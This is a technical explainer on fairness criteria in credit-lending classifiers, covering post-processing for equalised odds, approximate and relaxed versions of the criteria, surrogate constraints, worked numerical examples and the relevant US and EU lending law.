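### How far approximate versions can coexist

Exact equality is seldom necessary in practice, and a lender or regulator might accept gaps of a few points. For demographic parity and equalised odds, Matsui Smola and Smola give a simple lower bound:

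acceptance gap + violation ≥ base-rate gap × |TPR − FPR|

In the lending example the right-hand side is 0.08, which the lender can divide between the two criteria. If it kept Group 2's TPR and FPR at 0.70 and 0.30 and moved Group 1's to 0.66 and 0.26, the acceptance rates would be 50% for Group 1 and 46% for Group 2. The acceptance gap and the equalised-odds violation would both be 0.04, so the lender could meet both criteria within a tolerance of five percentage points.

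Precision is harder to equalise. If Group 1's TPR fell to 0.65 and its FPR rose to 0.35, each five points from Group 2's, its precision would be 73.6%, still 13 points above Group 2's. The tolerance narrows the precision gap, but bringing that gap within five points as well would take a much better model, one that cut Group 2's FPR from 0.30 to about 0.11 while keeping its TPR at 0.70.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem for scores. If calibration and both balance conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or repayers in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

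f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

As ε shrinks, f(ε) shrinks slowly. At ε = 0.05 it is about 0.32, so the theorem does not restrict groups whose base rates differ by 0.2. The theorem restricts them only when ε is below about 0.026. The bound is loose, however, so this does not mean that a 5% tolerance resolves the conflict. Under the same approximate conditions, applied directly to base rates of 60% and 40% with ε = 0.05, Group 2's repayers would still need an average score of at least 0.79.

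Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They allowed differences of five percentage points in FPR, FNR and precision, and searched five real data sets for selections of people that met all three limits. They tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, with precision capped at 70%, and varied the share of people selected. Only three combinations had no solution at any share. Solutions were more common when base rates were close together or near 50%. For example, they found none for a German exam where the base rates were 27% for rural and 9% for urban students, but found some for long commutes in New York, where base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups.

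These results are compatible with the theorems, which concern exact equality or much smaller tolerances. The search used the true labels to choose whom to select, so it shows only that a suitable selection exists, not that a model could find it from the features. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such models. Many of the combinations also had base rates only a few percentage points apart, where the conflict is small.

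A fixed tolerance is also lenient when few people are selected. If half the population has a positive label, selecting 5% with 70% precision gives a TPR of only 0.07 and an FPR of 0.03. FPRs of 0.02 in one group and 0.06 in another would pass, although the second is three times the first. This may help explain why the search succeeded for diabetes risk, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, but only when it selected 5% to 10% of patients. For a lender that approves about half its applicants, with base rates 20 points apart, the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision remains substantial.

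## Correcting a finished model to meet the criterion exactly

A lender can make an existing model's decisions satisfy equalised odds without retraining the model. Hardt and colleagues proposed a method for this in the paper that introduced the criterion. Their method sometimes changes the model's decision, with a probability that the lender calculates in advance for each combination of model output and applicant group. Changing a finished model's decisions is called post-processing, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for equalising error rates.

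To set the probabilities, the lender only needs to know how often each combination of group, outcome and prediction (approval or refusal) occurs. To apply them, it only needs each new applicant's group and prediction. It doesn't have to inspect the model or look at the features again.

### Four probabilities

With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, every applicant falls into one of four categories: Group 1 or Group 2, approved or refused by the model. The corrected rule consists of four numbers, which are the probabilities of final approval in each category. For a given group, let u be the probability for applicants whom the model approved and v the probability for those whom it refused. Leaving the model alone means u = 1 and v = 0. In general, the group's rates become

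new TPR = u × TPR + v × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = u × FPR + v × (1 − FPR)

In the lending example, Group 1's new TPR is 0.8u + 0.2v and its new FPR is 0.2u + 0.8v. Group 2 has its own u and v, and its rates are 0.7u + 0.3v and 0.3u + 0.7v. Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal TPRs and equal FPRs, which gives two linear equations in four unknowns. The expected number of mistakes is also a linear function of the four probabilities, as is the expected weighted total if some mistakes count more than others. Minimising either under these constraints is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly at this size. Each additional group adds two probabilities and two equations.

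### The best common point

The solution is easier to see on a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Each choice of u and v puts a group at one point. A group's possible points form a four-sided region whose corners correspond to refusing everyone (0, 0), approving everyone (1, 1), following the model, and doing the opposite. For Group 1, the last two corners are (0.20, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.20). For Group 2, they are (0.30, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.30).

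Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR, so the lender must choose a point where their regions overlap. Group 2's region is entirely inside Group 1's, so the lender can choose any point in Group 2's region. The 2,000 applicants include 1,000 repayers and 1,000 defaulters, so accuracy is highest where TPR − FPR is largest, which is at the corner where FPR is 0.30 and TPR is 0.70.

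Group 2 already meets the target. For Group 1, solving 0.8u + 0.2v = 0.7 and 0.2u + 0.8v = 0.3 gives u = 5/6 and v = 1/6, so the lender reverses one prediction in six at random. This changes about 167 decisions, of which 133 were correct. Among Group 1's repayers, 80 who would have been approved are refused and 20 who would have been refused are approved, so approvals fall from 480 to 420. Among its defaulters, approvals rise from 80 to 120.

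Equal opportunity does not require equal FPRs, so the lender can match the TPRs by randomly refusing one in eight of the Group 1 applicants the model approved. The table compares the most accurate solutions.

| | Original model | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 TPR | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Group 1 FPR | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| Group 2 TPR | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Group 2 FPR | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
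| Group 1 accuracy | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Group 2 accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 72.5% | 70% |

Both corrections make Group 1 worse off and leave every decision in Group 2 unchanged, which raises the question of whether they are justified. A lender that tolerated a small violation of the criterion would have to reverse fewer predictions.

One group's region does not always contain the other's. Suppose a model approves 50% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in one group, and 90% and 40% in the other. Neither group's point can be achieved in the other group. If repayers and defaulters are equally numerous overall, the best common point has a TPR of about 0.59 and an FPR of about 0.26. To reach it, the lender approves 18% of the applicants the model refused in the first group and refuses 34% of those it approved in the second.

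The best point also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose the lender in the running example earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses two on each default. If it could treat the groups separately, it would follow the model in Group 1, for a profit of 480 − 160 = 320, and refuse everyone in Group 2, where following the model would lose 80. Under equalised odds, its best option is still the common point of 0.30 and 0.70, where it earns 700 − 600 = 100 and Group 2 gets loans. If each default cost three units, that point would lose money, and the lender would do best to refuse all 2,000 applicants, which also satisfies equalised odds.

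### Correcting a score

A score contains more information than a decision, so it gives the lender more options, such as setting a different threshold for each group. Changing a group's threshold moves the group along its own ROC curve, so thresholds alone can equalise both rates only where the curves meet. All ROC curves meet at the two ends, where the lender refuses everyone or approves everyone. They may not meet anywhere else, or they may cross at a point with too many errors to be useful.

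Equal opportunity is easier to achieve, because the lender only has to choose a point with the same TPR on each group's curve. If the curves are continuous, one threshold per group is enough and no decision has to be random. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) also describes the most accurate classifier under equal opportunity as a separate threshold for each group on the true probability of a positive label.

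For equalised odds, Hardt and colleagues choose between two thresholds at random. Suppose Group 2 has an FPR of 0.30 and a TPR of 0.70. In Group 1, a strict threshold gives an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.50, and a lenient one gives 0.50 and 0.90. If the lender tosses a coin for each Group 1 applicant to decide which threshold to apply, the group's expected rates are halfway between, at 0.30 and 0.70, the same as Group 2's. The coin only matters for people who score between the two thresholds, since everyone above the strict one gets a loan and everyone below the lenient one does not.

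By varying the mix of two thresholds, the lender can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the ROC curve. A group's reachable points therefore fill the convex hull of its curve, which is the smallest region without dents that contains the curve. The lender again looks for the best point in the overlap of the groups' regions. At any given FPR, the group with the lowest curve limits the TPR for every group. That group can usually have a single threshold, while the others need a mixture to lower their TPR to match.

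Randomising between thresholds is less arbitrary than reversing one prediction in six at random. In the example, 400 of Group 1's applicants are decided by chance and the other 600 by their scores alone, whereas under random reversal even the applicant with the highest score could be refused. Usually, many mixtures of thresholds reach the same point. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, find the best target rates from the groups' convex hulls and then choose the mixture that changes the fewest original decisions on average.

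Working from scores can also improve accuracy, because the lender can move Group 2's threshold as well. Suppose 100 refused applicants in Group 2 each have a 45% chance of repaying. Approving them would add 45 repayers and 55 defaulters, so Group 2 would have ten fewer correct decisions. But its TPR would rise by 11 points and its FPR by only 9, because the group has fewer repayers than defaulters. Group 1 could then move to the new common point and gain about 31 correct decisions. Overall accuracy would be about 71% instead of 70%.

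### The FICO study

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850 and were grouped by whether the borrower was Asian, white, Hispanic or black. They counted a borrower as a defaulter if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the next 18 to 24 months.

Lenders often required a score of 620 for their best loans, and 18% of people with that score defaulted. The study assumed that lending at this score just breaks even, so the gain from 82 borrowers who repay equals the loss from 18 who default. Each default therefore costs about 4.6 times (82/18) what a borrower who repays brings in. The study then calculated the highest possible profit under five policies.

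| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds cost the lender 19.8% of its profit, compared with 7.2% for equal opportunity. The scores were most accurate for white borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that accuracy to reject more of the white borrowers who will default, but equalised odds forces it to classify every group as inaccurately as the group that is hardest to classify. The lender therefore lent more cautiously, which made loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people in all four groups. The single threshold cost almost no profit, but under it black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones.

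These percentages are shares of profit, not accuracy. If each repaid loan in the lending example earned as much as each default lost, the correction would reduce profit from 760 − 260 = 500 units to 700 − 300 = 400. That is a 20% fall in profit, while accuracy falls by five percentage points. The FICO figures also depend on the assumed cost ratio and on an unusually broad definition of default. Hardt and colleagues note that a score of 620 meant only about a 2% chance of default on an individual new loan. They chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds more clearly.

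### When the correction is nearly optimal

Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting a model afterwards gives results no worse than building the constraint in from the start, if the score is good enough. The ideal score is the Bayes-optimal one, which is the true probability of repayment given all the features and the group. The best classifier that satisfies equalised odds can always be derived from this score and the group alone.

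Any classifier that satisfies equalised odds can be replaced by a rule that uses only an applicant's group and true probability of repaying, without changing any error rate. The rule gives each applicant the decision that the classifier would make for a random member of the same group with the same probability. The error rates stay the same because, among people with the same group and probability, the remaining features carry no information about who will repay.

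A real score only approximates the ideal one. To measure how far off it is, apply the same threshold to both scores and compare the TPR and FPR in each group. The distance d is the largest difference found at any threshold. The theorem states that some equalised-odds classifier derived from the real score satisfies

expected loss ≤ lowest expected loss possible under equalised odds + 2√2 × d

The loss can be any bounded measure, such as the share of wrong decisions. If the two scores' rates never differ by more than one percentage point, correcting the real score gives a classifier at most 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the best one that meets the criterion. The proof is geometric. When the rates differ little, each group's ROC curve is close to its ideal curve, so the regions overlap at a point close to the ideal solution, and moving a short distance on the graph changes the loss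 only a little.

The theorem compares the corrected model with the best model that satisfies equalised odds. It does not limit how much worse the corrected model is than the original, and the difference may be large. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise improving the features and collecting more data first, and using the correction only when that is no longer an option.

### When it does no better than chance

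In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed a case where the correction fails completely. In it, half of all applicants repay, and 90% of repayers are in Group A while 90% of defaulters are in Group B. The only feature is whether the applicant has savings. In both groups, 80% of repayers have savings and 80% of defaulters do not.

Group membership predicts repayment better than savings do, so the most accurate classifier approves everyone in Group A and refuses everyone in Group B. It is right 90% of the time. Its decisions reveal only the applicant's group, so post-processing cannot separate repayers from defaulters within either group and can satisfy equalised odds only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan. That is right 50% of the time. Approving everyone with savings would also satisfy equalised odds and would be right 80%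 of the time.

This does not contradict the theorem, which requires a score close to the true probabilities. The most accurate *decisions* are not enough, because rounding a probability to yes or no can discard information the correction needs. The table gives the true probabilities for this example.

| | Chance of repaying | Most accurate decision | Decision based on savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, savings | 97% | Approve | Approve |
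| Group A, no savings | 69% | Approve | Refuse |
| Group B, savings | 31% | Refuse | Approve |
| Group B, no savings | 3% | Refuse | Refuse |

A lender with these four probabilities could reproduce the savings rule exactly by setting thresholds of 80% for Group A and 20% for Group B. With only the yes-or-no decisions, scored as 1 and 0, a threshold of 98% would approve everyone in Group A, whereas applying the same threshold to the true probabilities would approve nobody. The distance d is therefore 1, the largest possible value, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

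A model that produces scores can have the same problem. Woodworth and colleagues show that this happens when the training procedure restricts the model, for example to a single feature. The model then uses group membership instead of savings, even if it minimises squared error, which would lead an unrestricted model to the true probabilities. Every practical model is restricted in some way, and no model can learn the true probabilities exactly from a finite sample. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training itself must take account of the criterion, although their own procedure still adds a correction at the end.

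The example is extreme because few lenders have a sensitive attribute that predicts repayment better than all their other information. It still gives a good reason to correct scores rather than decisions, and to be wary when a model relies heavily on group membership or close substitutes for it.

### Random decisions

Under an exact correction, two applicants from the same group with identical files can get different answers. In the lending example, 80 creditworthy people in Group 1 lose a loan because of a random draw, so the lender could not tell them what to improve. Unless the lender kept a record of each draw, a refused applicant could apply again and hope for a different result.

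Satisfying equalised odds exactly often requires some randomness. Woodworth and colleagues point out that for many distributions, the only non-random rules that satisfy it are approving everyone and refusing everyone. A lender can limit the randomness to applicants with middling scores, but removing it altogether generally means accepting a weaker criterion, such as equal opportunity, or a small remaining violation.

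### Using group membership

The correction also treats people differently because of their group. In the lending example, if the model approves an applicant from Group 1, that person has a five-in-six chance of getting a loan, while an approved applicant from Group 2 always gets one. The lender must therefore know each applicant's group when deciding.

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) avoids this by running the model twice for each applicant, once for each value of the sensitive attribute, and averaging the two scores. On three standard data sets, the method reduced the average odds difference by up to 45% and changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. But it does not guarantee equalised odds, because it removes only the model's direct use of the attribute. If a lender's model already leaves the attribute out, the method would not change its scores.

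In the United States, group-specific thresholds by race or sex are generally unlawful in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits credit discrimination, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets the detailed rules. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", unless the law permits or requires it. Age is a partial exception, since a statistically sound scoring system may use it as long as it does not count against older applicants. Lenders often don't know applicants' race or sex anyway because, according to the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, they generally may not ask except for purposes such as monitoring compliance with the law.

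The rules on this point became stricter in 2026. Lenders can run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for their own programmes. Under the same rule, in force since 21 July, the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that disproportionately harm one group without a legitimate justification. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to look for unequal error rates, although the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

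Civil rights groups are challenging the rule in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in Massachusetts on 29 October, and the NCLC, a consumer law centre representing the plaintiffs, also reports an earlier case in the District of Columbia. Group-specific thresholds would remain unlawful even if the Massachusetts plaintiffs win, because those plaintiffs are not contesting the ban on considering race or sex in credit decisions.

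European Union law restricts both the data and their use. The General Data Protection Regulation (2016) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, when they strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. This exception does not in itself permit different thresholds for different groups of applicants. The Race Equality Directive (2000) forbids treating people less favourably because of their racial or ethnic origin in access to services available to the public, and a 2004 directive sets similar rules for sex.

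## Relaxed versions of the criterion and why they are used

Exact equalised odds is hard to achieve with finite data and practical training procedures, so most researchers use weaker versions. They may allow a small gap between groups' error rates, equalise only the true positive rates, or replace the error rates with quantities that are easier to optimise.

### Why exact equality is impractical

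A classifier can only approve a whole number of people, which limits the rates it can have on a given sample. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of a sample with two positive cases in one group and three in the other. The first group's TPR can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the two match only if the classifier approves all the positive cases or none of them. A larger sample may have the same problem. With 600 and 400 repayers, as in the lending example, the lender can match the TPRs at any multiple of 1/200. If there were 601 and 400, it could match them only at 0 and 1, although it could always bring them within a tenth of a percentage point of each other.

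Equal rates in a sample do not show that the rates are equal in the population. Even if both groups had a true positive rate of exactly 0.70 among past applicants, the rates among all future applicants would almost certainly differ slightly, and no finite sample could rule this out. A large enough sample can distinguish a classifier with no violation from one whose violation exceeds a chosen size, so a criterion that can be checked needs a tolerance.

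Often only random or trivial decisions satisfy exact equality. The requirement is stricter for scores, because their error rates must match across groups at every threshold. Woodworth and colleagues note that a linear score (a weighted sum of the features) can meet it only for rather special distributions, unless it gives everyone the same value.

The remaining obstacle is computing time. Suppose a lender wants the linear predictor with the lowest hinge loss among those whose decisions satisfy equalised odds. Hinge loss is a standard penalty that is zero for predictions that are correct by a sufficient margin and grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. Woodworth and colleagues prove that getting within ε of the lowest possible loss, while violating equalised odds by at most α, takes exponential time in the worst case whenever ε and α are both below 1/8.

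The proof assumes that refuting random K-XOR formulas is computationally hard. Such a formula is a long list of random conditions, each requiring an odd or an even number of K yes-or-no variables to be true. Refuting it means proving that no choice of values comes close to meeting all the conditions. Under this assumption, an earlier result shows that there are classification problems on which no fast method reliably does better than chance. Woodworth and colleagues take such a problem as one group and add a second group whose members have only two possible sets of features. They set the proportions so that matching the groups' error rates requires accurate predictions in the first group. A fast way to train the fair classifier would therefore solve the hard problem.

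The theorem holds even when violations of up to 1/8 are allowed, so tolerating a small gap does not by itself make training tractable in the worst case, though real data may be much easier. Correcting a finished model is still fast, because the lender takes the scores as given instead of searching for better ones.

### Allowing a small gap

The most direct relaxation sets a limit r, called the slack, on the violation. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, require

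|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b)| ≤ r

for both labels y and every pair of groups a and b. With r = 0 this is equalised odds, and with r = 1 it permits anything. Woodworth and colleagues use the same definition for two groups, and explain why the limit should apply to rates within groups and not to shares of the whole population. If a small group had 10 repayers in a population of 2,000, refusing all of them would affect only 0.5% of the population, although the group's TPR would be 0.

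Slack lets each group have its own point on the graph of TPR against FPR. Cruz and Hardt choose these points to minimise

cost of a false positive × P(Y = 0) × FPR + cost of a false negative × P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR)

Here FPR and TPR are the overall rates, which are averages of the groups' rates weighted by each group's share of the defaulters for FPR and of the repayers for TPR. Each group's point must lie in the region it can reach by mixing thresholds, and no two groups may differ by more than r in either rate. With finite data, these regions are polygons, so all the constraints are linear and the problem is a linear program with two unknowns per group. Cruz and Hardt published software for it because popular packages lacked an efficient way to correct a model to a chosen slack r.

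In the lending example, Group 2 keeps its FPR of 0.30 and TPR of 0.70, and Group 1 moves away from that point by r in each rate. For r up to 0.10,

accuracy = 0.70 + 0.5 × r

Each 0.01 of slack therefore adds half a percentage point, or ten correct decisions.

| Slack | Group 1 TPR | Group 1 FPR | Group 1 predictions reversed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 16.7% | 70% |
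| 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 13.3% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 8.3% | 72.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0% | 75% |

The gain is constant here because the lender has only the model's yes-or-no predictions. With a full score, the gain usually shrinks as r grows and never increases, because the best value of a linear program like this one has diminishing returns to slack. The first few points of slack therefore add at least as much accuracy as the same number of later points. Slack can also reduce the need for random decisions. In an illustration by Cruz and Hardt, exact equality requires some randomness, but a slack of 0.05 requires none.

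A given slack is harder to meet when there are more groups, since the violation depends on the two groups that differ most. When Cruz and Hardt predicted income from census data, their most accurate model had a violation of 0.38 across four racial groups. In a version of the experiment with only the two largest groups, the figure was 0.16.

Slack can also be a ratio. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) describes a rule under which a ratio τ of 1 means perfect fairness and lower values allow more disparity. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) gives an example in which no group's false negative rate may exceed 110% of the overall rate. In the lending example the overall rate is 0.24, so the limit would be 0.264, which Group 2 exceeds at 0.30. This version doesn't limit how far a group's rate can fall below the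 overall rate.

### Dropping the condition on false positives

Equal opportunity requires equal TPRs but does not constrain FPRs. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, recommends it where false negatives are the main concern, because it is easier to satisfy than equalised odds and permits a more accurate classifier. In the lending example, it allows 72.5% accuracy instead of 70%.

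A slack of 0.05 gives the same accuracy with a violation of only 0.05. Under equal opportunity, the FPRs are 0.175 and 0.30, so the violation is 0.125. This is *larger* than the original model's 0.10 because randomly refusing some approved applicants in Group 1 also lowers that group's FPR. Whether this matters depends on whom false positives harm. Default harms borrowers as well as the lender, and under equal opportunity would-be defaulters in Group 2 are much more likely to get a loan than those in Group 1. If only the lender lost money, applicants might have no complaint about unequal FPRs.

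Equal error rates do not guarantee equal harm either. Ramnarayan points out that refusing a loan to a creditworthy poor applicant does more damage than refusing one to an equally creditworthy rich applicant, since an extra dollar is worth more to someone with little money. Ramnarayan proposes weighting each mistake by its estimated harm and equalising the result across groups, which would mean lower false negative rates for poorer groups. A lender would then have to estimate how harm varies with income.

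### Replacing error rates with smoother quantities

Relaxations that allow slack or require only equal opportunity still constrain the error rates themselves, which are awkward to use in training. Most training methods follow the slope of the quantity they are minimising. An error rate changes only when a decision flips, and a small change in a model's weights usually flips none, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore constrain a surrogate, a smooth quantity that should rise and fall with the gap in error rates.

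Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, use the covariance between the sensitive attribute and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive for approvals and negative for refusals:

−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ ≤ c

Here zᵢ is person i's group, coded 0 or 1, z̄ is the average of these codes, dᵢ is the distance, and c is the limit. In a linear classifier, dᵢ is a weighted sum of the features, so the constraint is linear in the weights and the training problem stays convex. An optimiser therefore cannot get stuck at a poor solution. The trained classifier does not need an applicant's group as an input, which avoids one legal difficulty with group-specific thresholds.

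Zafar and colleagues designed this constraint for acceptance rates. It becomes a surrogate for equal opportunity when calculated only among repayers, and adding a second constraint among defaulters covers equalised odds. In 2018, Donini and colleagues proposed a similar constraint that limits the difference between the two groups' average distances among people with a positive label. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that the two constraints differ only by a constant factor. For example, with 600 repayers in one group and 400 in the other, the covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 times the difference in averages.

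Woodworth and colleagues propose equalised correlations. For a score R,

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A)

One relaxation lets the score vary with the group only as much as its relationship with the outcome would predict. For linear predictors, this condition is a single linear equation. The linear predictor that meets it with the lowest squared error can be calculated from the best unconstrained one, so correcting that model after training works as well as training with the constraint. If the features, group attribute and outcome are jointly Gaussian, any linear predictor that meets the condition also satisfies equalised odds, and the best equalised-odds predictor is itself linear.

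A yes-or-no label cannot be Gaussian, and without that assumption the condition can be very weak. In the lending example, with the decisions as the score and Groups 1 and 2 coded as 0 and 1, the left-hand side is −0.025 × 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.125 × (−0.05). Both equal −0.00625, so the original model satisfies equalised correlations exactly, despite its ten-point gaps. A model that was right about everyone in Group 1 and wrong about everyone in Group 2 would also satisfy the condition, despite an equalised-odds violation of 1.

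Another approach replaces decisions with predicted probabilities and compares their averages among repayers and among defaulters. These averages give the generalised error rates that Pleiss and colleagues used. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing such relaxed measures in 2018, and includes a version for false positive rates. In logistic regression, a common linear model, an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), converts the distance d into a probability, which, unlike d, always lies between 0 and 1.

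### How a model can satisfy a surrogate and still be unfair

Suppose two groups each contain ten repayers. In Group 1, all ten are at a distance of +1 from the boundary. In Group 2, two are at +9 and eight are at −1. The average distance is +1 in both groups, so the linear surrogate shows no gap, yet the lender approves every repayer in Group 1 and only two in Group 2. The table also shows what happens if the lender adds the same amount to every distance.

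| | Group 1 distances | Group 2 distances | Gap in averages | Group 1 TPR | Group 2 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | ten at +1 | two at +9, eight at −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| All distances raised by 2 | ten at +3 | two at +11, eight at +1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All distances lowered by 2 | ten at −1 | two at +7, eight at −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Lohaus and colleagues proved that any linear surrogate is insensitive to shifts in the scores. Adding a constant to every score moves both groups' averages equally, so the surrogate has the same value wherever the lender sets the threshold, even though the true gap can change completely.

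They also found that linear surrogates work worst with flexible models. Such a model can meet the constraint by moving a few people far from the boundary, like the two repayers at +9, while changing almost none of its decisions. In a test on 1,000 people from US census data, tightening the constraint made no difference to the true gap when the model was very flexible. Across six data sets, constraining the surrogate to exactly zero often left large gaps in acceptance rates or TPRs, and these gaps were usually larger with the more flexible of two types of model.

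Donini and colleagues gave a condition under which their surrogate is close to the true gap. Lohaus and colleagues object that this condition is hard to impose during training. A lender could check the condition after training, but could then measure the true gap directly.

Other surrogates have different weaknesses. In their paper on disparate mistreatment, Zafar and colleagues replaced the distance with a function that is flat on one side of the boundary. This function follows the true gap more closely but makes the training problem non-convex. Wu and colleagues keep the problem convex by combining an upper and a lower bound on the gap in acceptance rates, and their method comes with a guarantee on the result. On an artificial data set, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier met both constraints when the two limits were equal and no higher than 1.13. The guarantee was no use in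 that case because the gap can never exceed 1.

Their own solution uses a surrogate only to guide training. It searches for the surrogate weight at which the true gap is zero, measuring that gap for each weight it tries. They prove that such a weight exists under mild conditions, provided that some weights produce classifiers that favour one group and some produce classifiers that favour the other. Equalised odds would be harder to reach this way, because a single weight cannot generally bring two gaps to zero at once.

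Later work has mostly tried to make surrogates tighter. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) proposes a surrogate that performed better in its tests. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Yao, Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to people far from the decision boundary. These people made up 7.6% of cases in census data and 5.1% in the COMPAS data, and the models gave almost all of them a positive prediction. Yao and colleagues recommend a bounded surrogate such as the sigmoid, made steeper so that its values are closer to 0 or 1.

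How closely the surrogate gap matches the true gap depends on the steepness of the sigmoid. Suppose every repayer in Group 1 has a predicted probability of 0.6, while half of those in Group 2 have 0.8 and the other half 0.4. Both averages are 0.6, so the surrogate gap is zero, but with a threshold of 0.5 the TPRs are 1 and 0.5. Making the sigmoid ten times steeper changes the averages to 0.98 and 0.51, a surrogate gap of 0.47, which is close to the true gap of 0.5.

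If every surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1, on the same side as the decision, and the surrogate gap is at most ε, then the true gap is at most

(ε + γ) / (1 − γ)

For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, this is about 0.07. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) adapts a theorem of Yao and colleagues and gives the limit as ε + γ, which is slightly too low. If everyone in one group had a value of 0.9 and everyone in the other 0.1, the surrogate gap would be 0.8 and the true gap 1, but this formula would give a limit of 0.9. The difference is negligible when ε and γ are small. A linear surrogate has no such bound, because distances have no upper limit.

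Khatti and colleagues used census data and law school records to test how closely models met a requested ratio of acceptance rates. An ordinary sigmoid fell far from the target, while one 50 times steeper met it almost exactly. With a covariance constraint, they could not easily tell which limit c would produce the ratio they wanted. Yao and colleagues warn that a very steep surrogate makes training difficult because its slope is almost zero away from the boundary, although Khatti and colleagues did not have this problem with their algorithm.

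Both studies tested acceptance rates. The same argument applies to error rates, but each error rate depends on fewer people because it covers only those with one particular label. Whichever surrogate a lender uses, it should measure the true violation after training rather than rely on the surrogate value it constrained.

### Choosing the slack

The linear program finds the most accurate solution for any given r but does not determine which r to use. With a slack of 0.05 in the lending example, the lender can wrongly refuse up to 20 more of Group 2's 400 repayers than it would at Group 1's TPR, and it makes 50 more correct decisions than under exact equality. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with the other errors, and on how much inequality in those refusals people will tolerate.

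Researchers often report results for a range of tolerances instead of choosing one. Cruz and Hardt, for example, calculated solutions at intervals of 0.01, from exact equality up to the violation of the unconstrained model, and reported the whole curve. Studies and tools that need a single tolerance tend to use a round number, such as the five percentage points that Bell and colleagues allowed or the 0.1 in Holistic AI's documentation.

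Sampling error sets a practical minimum for the slack r, since nobody can check a slack much smaller than that error. Woodworth and colleagues therefore let their tolerance shrink as the sample grows. This minimum does not imply that a violation large enough to verify is acceptable.

A lender can also start by choosing how much accuracy to give up, a choice that implicitly includes a judgement about fairness. One version of Zafar and colleagues' method limits the increase in training loss and then makes the covariance as small as possible. They had in mind the "business necessity" defence in American discrimination law, under which an employer may justify some disparity but must keep it as small as its needs allow. If the lender in the example accepted an accuracy of 74%, one point below the original model, the smallest violation it could achieve would be 0.08.

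### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical tolerance in this field is the four-fifths rule from US employment regulation, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The rule concerns selection rates, not error rates. Zafar and colleagues note that anti-discrimination laws do not specify a formula, but that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces those laws in the workplace, supports this one. The table applies the rule to the lending example as an illustration.

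| | Acceptance rates, Groups 1 and 2 | Ratio | Equalised-odds violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56%, 46% | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Equal opportunity | 49%, 46% | 0.94 | 0.125 |
| Equalised odds | 54%, 46% | 0.85 | 0 |
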